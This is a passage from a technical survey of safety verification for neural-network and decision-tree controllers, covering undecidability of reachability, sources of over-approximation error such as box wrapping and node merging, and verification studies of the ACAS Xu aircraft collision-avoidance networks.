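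### Safety without a time limit

Many controllers run indefinitely, unlike those used only for the duration of an aircraft encounter. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes closed-loop verification tools as limited to finite horizons because their approximation errors compound from step to step. Proofs by invariants can avoid that limit because they do not follow the system step by step, although no method can settle every case.

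Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that it is undecidable whether a system with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given target set. For a safety check, the target is the unsafe set. The problem is undecidable even for a trivial plant whose next state is the network's output, so the difficulty in that case comes entirely from running the network in a loop.

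The proof turns a computer program into a control system. The program is a two-counter machine, which has numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one unless the counter is at zero, jumps to another line if a counter is at zero, or stops. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it ever stops.

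Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line p and the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes these three numbers as inputs and outputs their values after one more instruction. The network first has to detect which line is current. For whole numbers, a few ReLU nodes are enough, because the expression

ReLU(p − n + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − n) + ReLU(p − n − 1)

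equals 1 if p = n and 0 otherwise. For each line, one group of nodes computes such a signal. Another group carries out the line's instruction if the signal is 1 and passes the three numbers on unchanged if it is 0. All groups work in parallel, and the output layer adds up their results and subtracts the surplus copies.

The system starts at (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains the states whose line number is that of the stop instruction. The system reaches the target if and only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide which machines stop. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for every program, although longer programs need wider layers. One hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs, because seven runs of the loop can then replace one run of the deeper network.

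For some plants, a program can still confirm that a target is reachable. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, the program can compute the exact reachable set after each step and compare it with the target. The program stops if the target is reachable and runs forever if it is not, so the problem is called semi-decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for all plants that can be described by a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite strings, here the binary digits of real numbers. These include plants that switch between finitely many linear laws of motion. When the target is a set of unsafe states, a program can eventually find every failure of such plants, but it cannot confirm the safety of every safe system.

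The counters in this construction can grow without limit, whereas the variables of a real plant stay within a range. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that reachability without a time limit is still undecidable when the range is limited. The result holds for a state of four numbers between 0 and 1 and networks with at most four nodes in each hidden layer, even if the initial and target sets are boxes. The proof uses ever finer digits instead of large numbers. The digits of one number hold part of a computer's memory, and moving along the memory multiplies that number by four.

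No physical quantity is exact, so it matters how small disturbances affect the system. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems in which every step can add an error of up to ε. A system is robust if every state that remains reachable for all ε above zero is also reachable without error. Earlier work had shown that reachability is decidable for robust systems. The vehicle approaching the wall, with an unsafe limit of exactly 1, fails this kind of test because an arbitrarily small error could take it to the limit.

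### Decision trees as controllers

Schilling and Zimmermann's networks can output any number, whereas a classifier chooses from a finite list of commands. With the trivial plant used in their theorem, such a list would allow only finitely many states after the first step, making the question easy to decide. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the classifiers used as controllers in the aircraft study.

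A result on decision trees fills this gap. A decision tree is a controller that applies a series of tests such as "is x at most 3?" and issues the command at the leaf where the tests end. It differs from a reachability tree, which describes where the system can go. Schilling and colleagues pair decision trees with a plant that adds the current command to its state in each period. To simulate a line that increases the first counter, the controller issues the command (1, 0, 1), which adds one to that counter and one to the line number. Every program needs only finitely many such commands, so reachability without a time limit is undecidable for these controllers too.

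The construction also works for ReLU classifiers. At every sample, the state consists of whole numbers, and for whole numbers ReLU(a + 1 − x) − ReLU(a − x) is 1 if x is at most a, and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore compute every test, combine the results, and score the command at the correct leaf −1 and all others 0. Choosing the command with the lowest score then reproduces the decision tree. A single network is enough, so the undecidability does not depend on switching between networks.

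The problem for decision trees with this plant becomes decidable over a finite horizon, and Schilling and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable this way. Polynomial memory is enough because the program can guess a starting state and follow the run, storing only the current state and a step counter. They prove the hardness by simulating a computer whose memory is as long as its input, using one state variable for each memory cell.

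A verifier can use little memory and still take a long time. If it computes all reachable sets, it may divide each set at every leaf in every period. The drone's decision tree has 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, so a horizon of 30 periods allows up to 89³⁰ sets. The researchers were still able to verify the drone because a set usually reaches only one leaf.

Decision trees make one step of the verification easier because each test compares a single variable with a constant, which cuts a box into two smaller boxes with no loss of precision. *VESPA* (2026) uses such cuts to divide sets into pieces with one action each. Schilling and colleagues prove that if the plant's motion and the division of sets are computed exactly, the result contains exactly the reachable states. They call this relative completeness, and it holds for any controller with a finite list of commands. The procedure of Clavière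 and colleagues does not meet the condition because it copies the whole box to every child, as in the example with the wall.

Undecidability does not rule out proofs for individual systems. Schilling and colleagues stop exploring a branch if its set lies inside sets that the program has already explored at the start of earlier periods. If every branch stops this way, no new states can appear, and the finished tree covers unlimited time. They used this check to prove that a small decision-tree controller keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever.

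### A fixed number of steps

The undecidability proofs need unlimited time, because a simulated computer performs only finitely many instructions in a fixed number of steps. For a ReLU network that runs in a loop without a physical plant, limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable, but answering it may still take too much computation. Bournez and colleagues find that the difficulty depends on how the problem states the number of steps. If the description is at least as long as the number of steps, for example with one stroke per step, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for a single run of the network. If the number is written in binary, where 20 digits can express a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, so even checking a correctly guessed starting state can take exponential time. Both results hold for networks only four nodes wide, so narrow networks are no easier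 in the worst case. Bournez and colleagues add that such an analysis does not by itself explain how verification tools perform on trained networks.

Clavière and colleagues attribute undecidability to nonlinear plants, and this undecidability does not depend on the controller. In the standard proof, as Blanc describes it, the system's motion simulates a computer, and the system reaches the target if and only if the computer halts. This proof also concerns unlimited time, so it does not by itself settle whether reachability is decidable for a 20-second encounter. Over a finite horizon, the difficulty is usually precision. A program can often compute the motion to any desired accuracy but not exactly, so it may be unable to tell whether a path just touches the unsafe set or just misses it.

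Networks that use the smooth sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) raise the same problem. A program can analyse a single run of a ReLU network exactly, because the network uses only addition, multiplication by constants and comparison with zero. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) proves that questions about a single run are decidable under certain conditions on the weights and input ranges. For deeper networks, these questions are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about the exponential function, is true. Without the conjecture, they are still decidable if one relaxes every constraint by a small margin δ.

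A similar margin determines whether finer splitting can make a reachability tree succeed. Suppose that the initial set is closed and bounded, and that the system would keep some distance from the unsafe set throughout the horizon however each tie between scores is broken. Suppose also that the verifier does not merge nodes, and its enclosures and score bounds become exact as the boxes and time steps shrink. In a small enough box, the verifier then keeps only commands whose scores are tied or nearly tied, and every branch stays close to a run that keeps its distance. Splitting the initial set finely enough therefore proves safety for the whole horizon. This is why finer cuts succeed in the wall example for every limit below 1, but not for 1, where the outcome depends on a tie. The argument gives no practical bound on the number of pieces. For quantised systems, in which the controller receives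 rounded measurements, there is a complete method that needs no such margin.

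## Where approximation error enters and how it is reduced

At every control step, a verifier encloses curved motion in boxes, bounds a network's scores, compares the bounds and copies sets from parents to children. It may merge nodes when a level of the tree gets too large. Each of these operations can add states that the real system never reaches, and these extra states can keep a command in the tree that no real state would trigger. All of these errors can be reduced, but most remedies need more computation at each node or more nodes.

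### Boxes around turning motion

The aircraft model uses coordinates that turn with the ownship. During a strong turn, the intruder's position therefore rotates around the ownship by three degrees every second, in addition to its other motion. If the possible positions form a square, the square is tilted after one second, and the verifier must enclose it in a larger upright box. Over the next second, that box rotates too, including the corners that no real intruder occupies, and needs a still larger box around it. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

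The smallest upright box around a square tilted by a small angle θ has sides cos θ + sin θ times as long as the square's. For three degrees, the factor is 1.051. If a new box is drawn every second during a strong turn, after 20 seconds the sides have grown by a factor of 1.051²⁰, about 2.7, and the area by a factor of about 7. With exact headings and speeds, the real set of positions keeps its size and turns by 60 degrees, so a single box drawn around it at the end would be only 1.37 times as wide as the original square.

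Larger boxes widen the network's input intervals, which widens the score intervals and adds branches. For example, a network might select "weak left" only when the intruder is more than 150 ft to the right. If the real positions extend to 120 ft but the box extends to 160 ft, the tree gains a spurious branch for "weak left".

Clavière and colleagues use ten integration steps per period, which requires ten enclosures per node instead of one and does not stop the wrapping. Ten tilts of 0.3 degrees per period, with a new box after each, enlarge the sides by a factor of 2.8 over 20 seconds, slightly more than one tilt of three degrees per period does. Jiang (2023) also notes in a master's thesis, *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, that smaller steps reduce some of the error of boxes, but that rotations and shears cause large errors at any step size.

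Rotating a star set adds no error, so linear motion causes no wrapping. But the aircraft equations contain the sine and cosine of an uncertain heading, so a verifier that uses star sets must still add a margin for these nonlinear terms.

Another remedy is to carry a Taylor model from step to step, which consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested this on a mechanical system with a rotating mass and a motor. The system has four state variables, its controller is a network with 300 hidden nodes, and the initial box is only 0.01 wide in each variable. When the verifier passed on only the range of the network's output, the sets became too large to continue after two control steps. When it passed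 on a polynomial and an error interval instead, the computation continued beyond 20 steps.

Such formulas take a lot of computation. Dutta and colleagues fit a polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs of the network, approximate it by linear pieces, and solve optimisation problems to bound the difference between those pieces and the network. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) states that sampling-based methods cannot handle more than a few dimensions, although Dutta and colleagues report examples with up to 17 state variables. Wang and colleagues instead build Taylor models layer by layer. They report that formulas often allow larger initial sets and longer horizons than plain ranges do, but require heavy polynomial arithmetic.

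A Taylor model cannot replace the branching for a controller with a finite list of commands, because the turn rate jumps at a decision boundary, for instance from three degrees per second left to three degrees per second right. A polynomial is continuous, so its error interval there would have to be at least six degrees per second wide, enough to include every command. A verifier can still use Taylor models for the aircraft's motion within each branch, where the command is constant during a period.

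### Loose score bounds

Plain interval arithmetic treats the nodes of a layer as if they varied independently. For example, if an input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden nodes compute x + 1 and x + 2, and the output is the first node minus the second, then the output is always −1. Interval arithmetic puts the hidden nodes in [1, 2] and [2, 3], and therefore the output in [−2, 0]. A tool with symbolic bounds subtracts x + 2 from x + 1 and gets exactly −1.

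This works until a ReLU node receives values of both signs. If its input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, no single linear formula describes the node's output, so the tool encloses the output between straight lines. The usual upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the true output at both ends of the range and lies furthest above it at z = 0. The largest gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 0.25 for a range from −0.5 to 0.5. Later layers multiply these gaps by their weights and add them up.

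Halving the input box therefore shrinks the gaps at nodes whose input can still have either sign. It also restricts the input of other nodes to one sign, which makes the linear formula exact there.

A small increase in one bound can add several branches to the tree at once. In the score table for the head-on encounter, the upper bound of 0.30 for "clear of conflict" excludes both strong turns, whose lower bounds are 0.32 and 0.35. If a looser tool returned 0.36, neither turn would be excluded, and the node would have five children instead of three.

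Some tools return more than intervals. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses CROWN, which encloses each output between two linear functions of the network's inputs. Unlike an interval, these functions show where in the box a score is high or low, which a verifier needs when it compares scores or cuts sets.

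### Comparing scores that share an input

Even exact intervals for every score can produce spurious branches, because the scores all depend on the same state. The scores t and t + 0.1 from the earlier example have overlapping intervals, but the second is always higher. Bounding the difference between the scores directly fixes this.

This requires only a small change to the network. Let h be the list of values from the last hidden layer, and let command c have the score w_c · h + b_c. The difference between the scores of c and d is then

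(w_c − w_d) · h + (b_c − b_d),

which has the same form as an ordinary output. The verifier adds it to the output layer and computes its bounds. If the lower bound is positive, c scores higher than d in every state of the node, so c can never have the lowest score and the verifier drops it. For the scores t + 0.1 and t, the terms in t cancel and the difference is exactly 0.1. Five commands form ten pairs, so the aircraft networks would need ten extra outputs and no extra hidden nodes.

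Testing pairwise score differences still leaves some spurious branches in the tree. Suppose the controller chooses the command with the lowest score, and commands A, B and C have scores x, 1 − x and 0.6, where x lies between 0 and 1. C is never chosen, because A or B always scores 0.5 or less. But C scores lower than A when x is above 0.6, and lower than B when x is below 0.4. Neither C's score minus A's nor C's score minus B's is positive for every x, so the pairwise test keeps C.

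A joint test checks whether any single state satisfies all the conditions for C. Here the conditions are 0.6 ≤ x and 0.6 ≤ 1 − x, and no x satisfies both. Where the network is linear, these conditions are linear inequalities, and a linear program can determine whether they have a common solution. The test requires solving up to one linear program per command for each linear piece of the network.

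### What happens after a spurious branch

A spurious branch makes the analysis use the wrong network. Suppose every real state in a node triggers "clear of conflict", but loose bounds also allow "strong left". At the next step, the selection rule assigns the strong-left network to the spurious child. In the real encounter, the clear-of-conflict network would run on those states, and its scores might be quite different.

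Analyzing later steps more precisely does not correct the mistake. The strong-left network may choose "strong left" for the states in the child, so even an exact analysis of that network would continue the branch. Katz and colleagues observed a bias towards repeating the previous command, which makes this more likely. One loose bound can therefore lead the analysis to include five seconds of strong turning at 700 ft per second, which turns the ownship by 15 degrees and moves it about 455 ft sideways, nearly the radius of the collision circle.

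### Cutting a set along the decision boundary

When a set of states can lead to either of two commands, the verifier can keep in each child node only the states that lead to that child's command. In the wall example, one cut at a distance of 3 was enough. Star sets allow similar cuts with many variables.

Let the states in a node be s = c + Vα, where the weights α satisfy Cα ≤ d. In a region where no ReLU node changes sign, the scores are linear functions of the same weights, y = k + Wα. Command i has the lowest score if, for every other command j,

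k_i + W_i α ≤ k_j + W_j α,

where W_i is row i of W. Moving the weights to one side gives

(W_i − W_j) α ≤ k_j − k_i.

This is a linear constraint on α. The child for command i keeps the centre and directions of its parent's star and adds one such constraint for each rival command. If no α satisfies all the constraints, the child is empty and the verifier drops it, so the cut also performs the joint test.

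As an example, take a vehicle whose position p is between 0 and 2 and whose speed v is between 0 and 1 per period. The star has the centre (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, so that p = α₁ and v = α₂. The network gives "go" the score α₁ + α₂ and "brake" the score 3 − α₁ − α₂. Both scores range from 0 to 3, so a comparison of intervals keeps both commands. The cut for "go" is

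α₁ + α₂ ≤ 3 − α₁ − α₂, or α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1.5.

As in the aircraft model, the new command takes effect only at the end of the period. Until then the vehicle keeps its current speed, so its final position is p + v. This motion changes the star's directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1) but does not change its weights, so the constraint from the start of the period still selects the right states at the end. The vehicle is at 1.5 or less in the "go" child and at 1.5 or more in the "brake" child.

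With boxes, both children would receive all positions from 0 to 3 and all speeds from 0 to 1, an area of 3 each. The two cut sets have an area of 1 each, overlap only where the scores are tied, and together make up the real reachable set. With the cut sets, the network for "go" has to handle positions only up to 1.5 at the next step. With boxes, it would also have to handle positions between 1.5 and 3, which occur only with "brake".

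*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the shared weights matter for a controller with a continuous output. In its emergency braking system for a car, one network chooses the brake force, and a second network converts the force and the car's speed into an acceleration. Methods based on intervals or ordinary polyhedra treat force and speed as independent, and their errors became too large after two time steps. An approximate method with star sets had almost no error for the first 45 of 50 steps. The controller does not choose from a list of commands, so there are no scores to compare, but the paper intersects a star with a half-space by the same rule as the cut above.

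The main drawback of an exact cut is that the number of stars can double at every ReLU node, because the verifier has to split stars there to keep the network linear on each one. In the tests of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, nnenum runs its exact analysis only if its fast over-approximation leaves more than one advisory possible. The exact analysis then splits the set into smaller sets with one advisory each.

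Linear score bounds allow a cut that takes less computation. Suppose a linear function L(α) is never greater than the score of i minus the score of j. In any state where the controller chooses i, that difference is zero or negative, so L(α) is too. The verifier can add L(α) ≤ 0 to the child for i without losing a real state or splitting the star at any ReLU node. The children overlap in a band around the decision boundary, and the band narrows as the bounds improve.

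The motion of a nonlinear plant is a further source of error, because it does not map a star exactly to a star. In NNV, the other tool that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use, the program CORA encloses the motion in several smaller steps. With nnenum, they instead approximate the motion by a linear function computed from simulations within each set. This is faster, but the approximation encloses the motion only if the verifier also adds a bound on its error.

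Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, NNV and nnenum were the only tools that could verify the switching aircraft networks without modification. Puthumanaillam and colleagues have since used Verse together with nnenum, and VESPA is now available for decision-tree controllers.

### A classification layer without a cut

In Jiang's thesis, a verifier analyses the hidden layers exactly but omits the cut. The controller is a single network that receives the plant's state and the number of the current mode. It outputs one number, which a final layer rounds to the nearest value on a list. For a reactor with two cooling rods, the list is 50 for no rod, 56 for the first rod, 60 for the second and 0 for shutdown.

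The analysis splits stars at the ReLU nodes and computes the exact output range for each star. It then finds every listed value that some number in that range rounds to, and creates one new star for each value. The list of possible commands for each star is exact, and the thesis describes the procedure as exact. But every new star keeps the old star's constraints unchanged, so the result no longer shows which states lead to which command. The plant computation then applies each command to the whole set.

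Two more constraints on each star, limiting the output to between 53 and 58, would have made the missing cut. The nearest value for outputs in that range is 56, and the output on each star is a linear function of the weights. In Jiang's construction the initial weights are the state variables, so the constraints would directly describe the states in which the first rod is selected.

In the reactor test, the temperature starts between 510 and 520 °C, the controller runs once per second, and temperatures of 500 °C or less and 560 °C or more are unsafe. The tree had one branch for the first ten steps and then grew from 3 branches to 38 within six steps. The computed sets entered both unsafe regions, although all simulated runs stayed safe. Cool states received a cooling rod and hot states received none. The plant added to the spread, because in every mode except shutdown the difference between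 two temperatures grows by about 10.5% per second.

More precise shapes did not solve the problem. Jiang repeated the analysis with polytopes stored by their corners, which took 93 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for boxes, but the area that the sets covered on a plot of temperature against time fell by less than 2%. This suggests that most of the excess came from applying every command to whole sets. In a simpler test with a thermostat, polytopes reduced the corresponding area by 38%, but the result was again inconclusive even though the simulated runs were safe.

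The single output also adds branches to the tree. It varies continuously with the state, so it cannot go from 50 to 60 without passing through the numbers that round to 56. Between the states where the controller chooses no rod and those where it chooses the second rod, there must therefore be a band where it chooses the first. A network with a separate score for each command does not impose this order.

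### Growth and pairing

With P commands, a tree can have P^q leaves after q control steps. Real trees are smaller because most nodes have only one or two possible commands, but small differences in the average number of children compound with each step. An average of 1.5 children per node gives about 3,300 leaves after 20 steps, while an average of 1.2 gives 38. Removing a few spurious branches can therefore save more time than computing the tighter bounds takes.

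A verifier can also create unnecessary sets if it stores the sets and their advisories in separate lists. The link between each advisory and its set is then lost, so the program has to try every combination. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate this with a count that assumes two possible advisories for every set. One set leads to two sets at step two. The next analysis yields eight advisories, but only five different ones exist, so the program combines those five with the two sets and obtains ten sets at step three. The number of sets then grows fivefold at each step. If the program stores each advisory with its own set, the number only doubles at each step.

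| Control step | Every set with every advisory | Each set with its own advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 250 | 16 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 32 |
| 10 | 781,250 | 512 |

The unpaired version is also less accurate, because most of its combinations never occur in the real system. Pairing removes these combinations without losing precision, but the number of sets still grows exponentially. With two advisories per set, the paired version would reach 524,288 sets at step 20.

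### Merging and its cap

Clavière and colleagues cap the number of nodes in each level by repeatedly merging the two nodes with the same command whose centres are closest. They set the cap to five, its minimum. The program then expands at most five nodes per level, which have at most 25 children in total, and merges the children down to at most five.

A merged box can be far larger than the boxes it replaces. For example, two squares with 100 ft sides, whose centres are 400 ft apart along both axes, cover 20,000 square feet in total, while the smallest box around them covers 250,000 square feet.

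The position of the extra area can matter more than its size. In a head-on encounter, some branches may pass the intruder on the left and others on the right. Once both groups return to "clear of conflict", the program may merge them because they have the same command. The new box fills the gap between the two groups. If the collision circle lies in that gap, two safe branches become one inconclusive branch. A higher cap makes such merges rarer but requires more computation.

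The choice of distance also affects the result. Clavière and colleagues add squared differences in feet and in radians without scaling them, so a large difference in heading has little effect. Two boxes whose centres are 10 ft apart, with headings that differ by 0.5 radians, count as closer than two boxes 11 ft apart with the same heading. Merging the first pair produces a box with a heading range of at least 0.5 radians, which at 600 ft per second spreads the intruder's possible positions by about 300 ft within one second. Dividing each variable by a typical width before measuring distance would avoid this problem.

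Merging adds little error when the sets stay close together. For the braking car, Tran and colleagues compared an exact analysis, in which the number of stars grows, with one that replaces all the stars with a single box after every step. Over 50 steps, the exact analysis took 831 seconds and the merged one took 104, and their reachable sets were nearly the same. The car has only two state variables and moves in a straight line towards an obstacle, so its runs do not spread apart the way those of turning aircraft can.

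### Splitting the initial set

Split refinement reduces several errors at once. A smaller initial box leads to smaller boxes later, fewer ReLU nodes that change sign, and narrower score intervals. Merging also adds less error, because each piece has its own tree and the program never joins states from different trees.

If a tree does not prove safety, Clavière and colleagues halve its initial box along the intruder's two position coordinates and its heading. This gives 2³ = 8 smaller boxes, each with a new tree. They allow two rounds of splitting, so one initial box can require 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 trees. As an improvement, they propose splitting only along the variable that most influences the system. Two rounds would then require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 trees, but a poor choice of variable would leave the important intervals as wide as before.

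Uniform splitting becomes computationally intensive because decision boundaries are surfaces. Dividing each side of a three-dimensional initial set into n parts gives n³ pieces, and a smooth boundary passes through roughly n² of them. The share of pieces on the boundary is therefore about 1/n, so halving it means doubling n, which takes eight times as many trees. Most of the additional trees start in places where the larger boxes already produced an unambiguous result.

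Adaptive methods split only where the error is large. Harapanahalli and colleagues base theirs on a bound for the distance between a real run and the edges of the computed box. Without disturbances, and for a controller that acts continuously, the distance after time t is at most

e^(ct) · w + ℓ · η · (e^(ct) − 1)/c.

Here w is the initial distance, η is the largest error in the network bounds, ℓ measures how strongly the controller's output affects the plant, and c is the rate at which the boxes grow. For the rotating square, c is the turn rate, 0.052 radians per second, so the first term grows by a factor of 2.85 in 20 seconds, close to the 2.8 found above for ten boxes per second.

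Splitting boxes into smaller ones reduces w, but η falls only if the verifier also analyses the network again for each smaller box. That analysis usually takes the most computation, so the algorithm limits splitting and re-analysis separately. Beyond a chosen depth, it keeps splitting boxes but reuses the linear network bounds from the larger box, which remain valid for every part of it.

The algorithm decides when to split by simulating a fraction of the control period and estimating how wide the box will be at the end of the period. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and halves the box in every dimension. In a test with a model vehicle, this method took 3.3 seconds and gave a final volume of 0.787, compared with 4.3 seconds and 0.803 when the initial set was split to the same depth in advance. On a simpler linear system, Harapanahalli and colleagues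 report a 33% gain in accuracy in a quarter of the time that earlier partitioning methods needed.

Those controllers have continuous outputs. Width is a less suitable criterion for splitting when a controller chooses from a list of commands, because a wide box that crosses no decision boundary needs no splitting, while a narrow box that crosses one produces a branch. A better rule is to split a set when more than one command remains possible. nnenum does this at each control step, whereas NNV divides the initial set in advance.

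Splitting a box during the encounter avoids repeating the earlier steps, but the smaller boxes together still contain any unreachable states the larger box had already gained. Splitting the initial set instead repeats the whole computation, but the smaller boxes may never gain those states.

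## Forward computations on aircraft collision avoidance

Clavière and colleagues used split refinement to cover every position at which an intruder could enter the ownship's sensor range. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the five equal-altitude ACAS Xu networks safe for 90.3% of the starting states. Other groups have completed proofs, but only for a few selected encounters or much slower aircraft. The results are hard to compare, mainly because the aircraft have very different amounts of time to react.

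### Coverage of the starting states

In the study by Clavière and colleagues, the ownship's sensors reach 8,000 ft, so the intruder first appears on a circle of that radius, with any heading that points into the circle. The ownship flies at 700 ft per second and the intruder at 600, and the first command is "clear of conflict". The researchers divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings at each arc into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gave 198,764 cells. For each cell's tree, they allowed five nodes per level and two rounds of splitting, with each split dividing a box into eight. The smallest boxes cover a heading range of 0.0025 radians.

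They measured the result by its coverage, in which a box counts for less the more often they had split it:

c = (100 / K₀) · (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64)

Here K₀ is the number of original cells, n₀ is the number of boxes proved safe without splitting, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers proved safe after one and two splits. Suppose 80 of 100 cells are proved safe without splitting. Splitting the other 20 gives 160 smaller boxes, of which 100 are proved safe. Splitting the remaining 60 gives 480 boxes, of which 240 are proved safe. The coverage is then (80 + 100/8 + 240/64)/100 = 96.25%.

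Coverage is only roughly the share of starting states proved safe, because a box also contains positions that are not on the circle. Where the circle runs diagonally, halving a box in both position coordinates produces four quarters, and the arc passes mainly through two of them, but the formula weights all four equally. Coverage isn't a probability either, because it weights all arcs and headings equally, and real traffic is not evenly distributed across them.

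The method was inconclusive for the remaining 9.7%, about 1.2 million of the smallest boxes. In each box's tree, at least one branch touched the collision circle or was still within sensor range after 20 seconds. The states that touched the circle may all be unreachable, and some of the encounters may last longer than 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues did not look for real collisions in these boxes.

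However, full coverage was impossible. If an intruder starts directly ahead and flies straight at the ownship, the aircraft close at 1,300 ft per second and draw level after about 6.2 seconds. "Clear of conflict" stays in force for the first second, which leaves 5.2 seconds for turning. A strong turn for all of that time moves the ownship only about 485 ft sideways, and it needs 500 ft to avoid a near mid-air collision. No controller with these turn rates and this delay can prevent a near mid-air collision from that starting state, or from others very close to it.

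Most of the starting states require no avoidance, because only about 3.3% would lead to a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft turned. For a given intruder heading, the intruder hits the 500 ft circle only if it starts within about 3.6 degrees of one particular point on the sensor circle. This arc is 4% of the half circle from which the heading points inwards. The average over all headings is slightly lower because no starting state with a heading within about 31 degrees of the ownship's leads to a collision. A collision at such a heading would require the ownship to catch up with the slower intruder, and the starting set excludes these encounters because the intruder's heading then points out of the circle.

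A controller that always chose "clear of conflict" would therefore be safe in almost 97% of the starting states, more than the 90.3% proved for the networks. Coverage measures how much the verifier could decide and is a poor measure of how well the networks avoid collisions. Coverage among the 3.3% of states that require a turn would be more informative.

Undecided states were most common for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, where coverage was around 75%, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. These regions also took longer to analyse, at about 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft of the circle, compared with 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. About twenty such stretches out of a hundred would account for the entire 12 days.

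Clavière and colleagues suggest that intruders from the sides cause the most critical situations and that engineers could retrain the networks with more data from these regions. But a case can be hard to verify without being dangerous. An intruder from the side usually approaches more slowly than one from straight ahead, so the tree has more levels on which errors can grow, and the encounter is more likely to outlast the 20-second limit. The results were roughly the same on the left and right, as expected from the problem's symmetry.

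### Encounters with more warning

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified ten encounters in which the aircraft start much further apart. All ten use the same five ACAS Xu networks, with the aircraft at equal altitude and a control period of two seconds.

| Encounter | Intruder's starting position | Distance (ft) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Ownship's speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | left | 43,736 | 1,050 | 954.6 |
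| Right abeam | right | 43,736 | 750 | 609.3 |
| Left closing | ahead, left | 43,736 | 300 | 362.3 |
| Right closing | ahead, right | 43,736 | 450 | 636.2 |
| Right isosceles | ahead, right | 87,472 | 1,145 | 1,145.9 |
| Left gaining | behind, left | 43,736 | 600 | 204.9 |
| Right gaining | behind, right | 43,736 | 200 | 100 |
| Intruder tail chase | behind | 43,736 | 900 | 462.6 |
| Ownship tail chase | ahead | 43,736 | 60 | 497.4 |
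| Head-on | ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

In nine of the cases, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules usually keep opposing traffic at least 1,000 ft apart in altitude. The speeds and headings have exact values, and only the ownship's position is uncertain. It can vary by 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or backwards, so the initial set is a rectangle with an area of 4 million square feet.

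Both verification tools, NNV and nnenum, found all ten encounters safe. NNV took an average of 140,819 seconds (about 39 hours) per encounter, and nnenum took 172 seconds. The paper's conclusion gives the difference as about four orders of magnitude, but these averages differ by a factor of about 800.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also compared these times with how long simulations take. In the time nnenum needs, one could run about half a million simulations, or 0.13 per square foot of the initial set. NNV's time would allow 114 per square foot, but even that many would not be a proof.

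The computed sets also show how the ownship avoids the intruder. When the intruder comes from one side, the ownship turns towards the other. In the ownship tail chase, the set splits in two. The ownship passes the slow intruder on the left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft left of the centre line, and on the right otherwise. In the head-on encounter, it uses only weak right turns.

The star-set tools verified their entire region, while the method of Clavière and colleagues reached only 75% for intruders from the sides. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider this a clear improvement, but the two initial sets have little in common. The set behind the 75% figure includes all inward headings from every position on the relevant parts of a circle 8,000 ft away, whereas the star-set tools were tested on seven encounters with one heading each, starting at least 43,736 ft away.

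The time available to react differs even more. In eight of the ten encounters, the aircraft would meet after 100 seconds if neither turned. In the older study, an intruder on a collision course at right angles to the ownship reaches the 500 ft circle after about eight seconds. With 100 seconds to react, even a weak turn can produce a wide separation, so the verifier's sets can have much larger errors before they touch the circle. Star sets are more precise than boxes, but measuring how much of the improvement is due to star sets would require testing both methods on the same initial set.

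In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues also studied encounters with long warning times. They trained 50 networks on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 nodes, and all 50 together take up 792 kB. The networks choose the same advisory as the original lookup table in 94.4% of the table's states.

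For the closed loop, Irfan and colleagues set the ownship's speed to 186 ft per second and the intruder's to 142. The grid of positions extends to 36,656 ft, so aircraft starting at its edge take more than 110 seconds to meet, even head-on. In the model, the ownship makes strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second, slightly faster than the 3.0 the advisory specifies.

The forward computations used the cell-based method of Julian and Kochenderfer, which covers the whole range of positions and headings with cells instead of growing a tree from each starting set. A first grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to prove safety. A second grid of 34.6 million cells kept the same one-degree heading ranges but divided positions more finely, which was enough to prove that the aircraft are at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally when they reach the same altitude. Computing the advisories took an average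 of about three hours per network on the coarse grid and four on the fine one.

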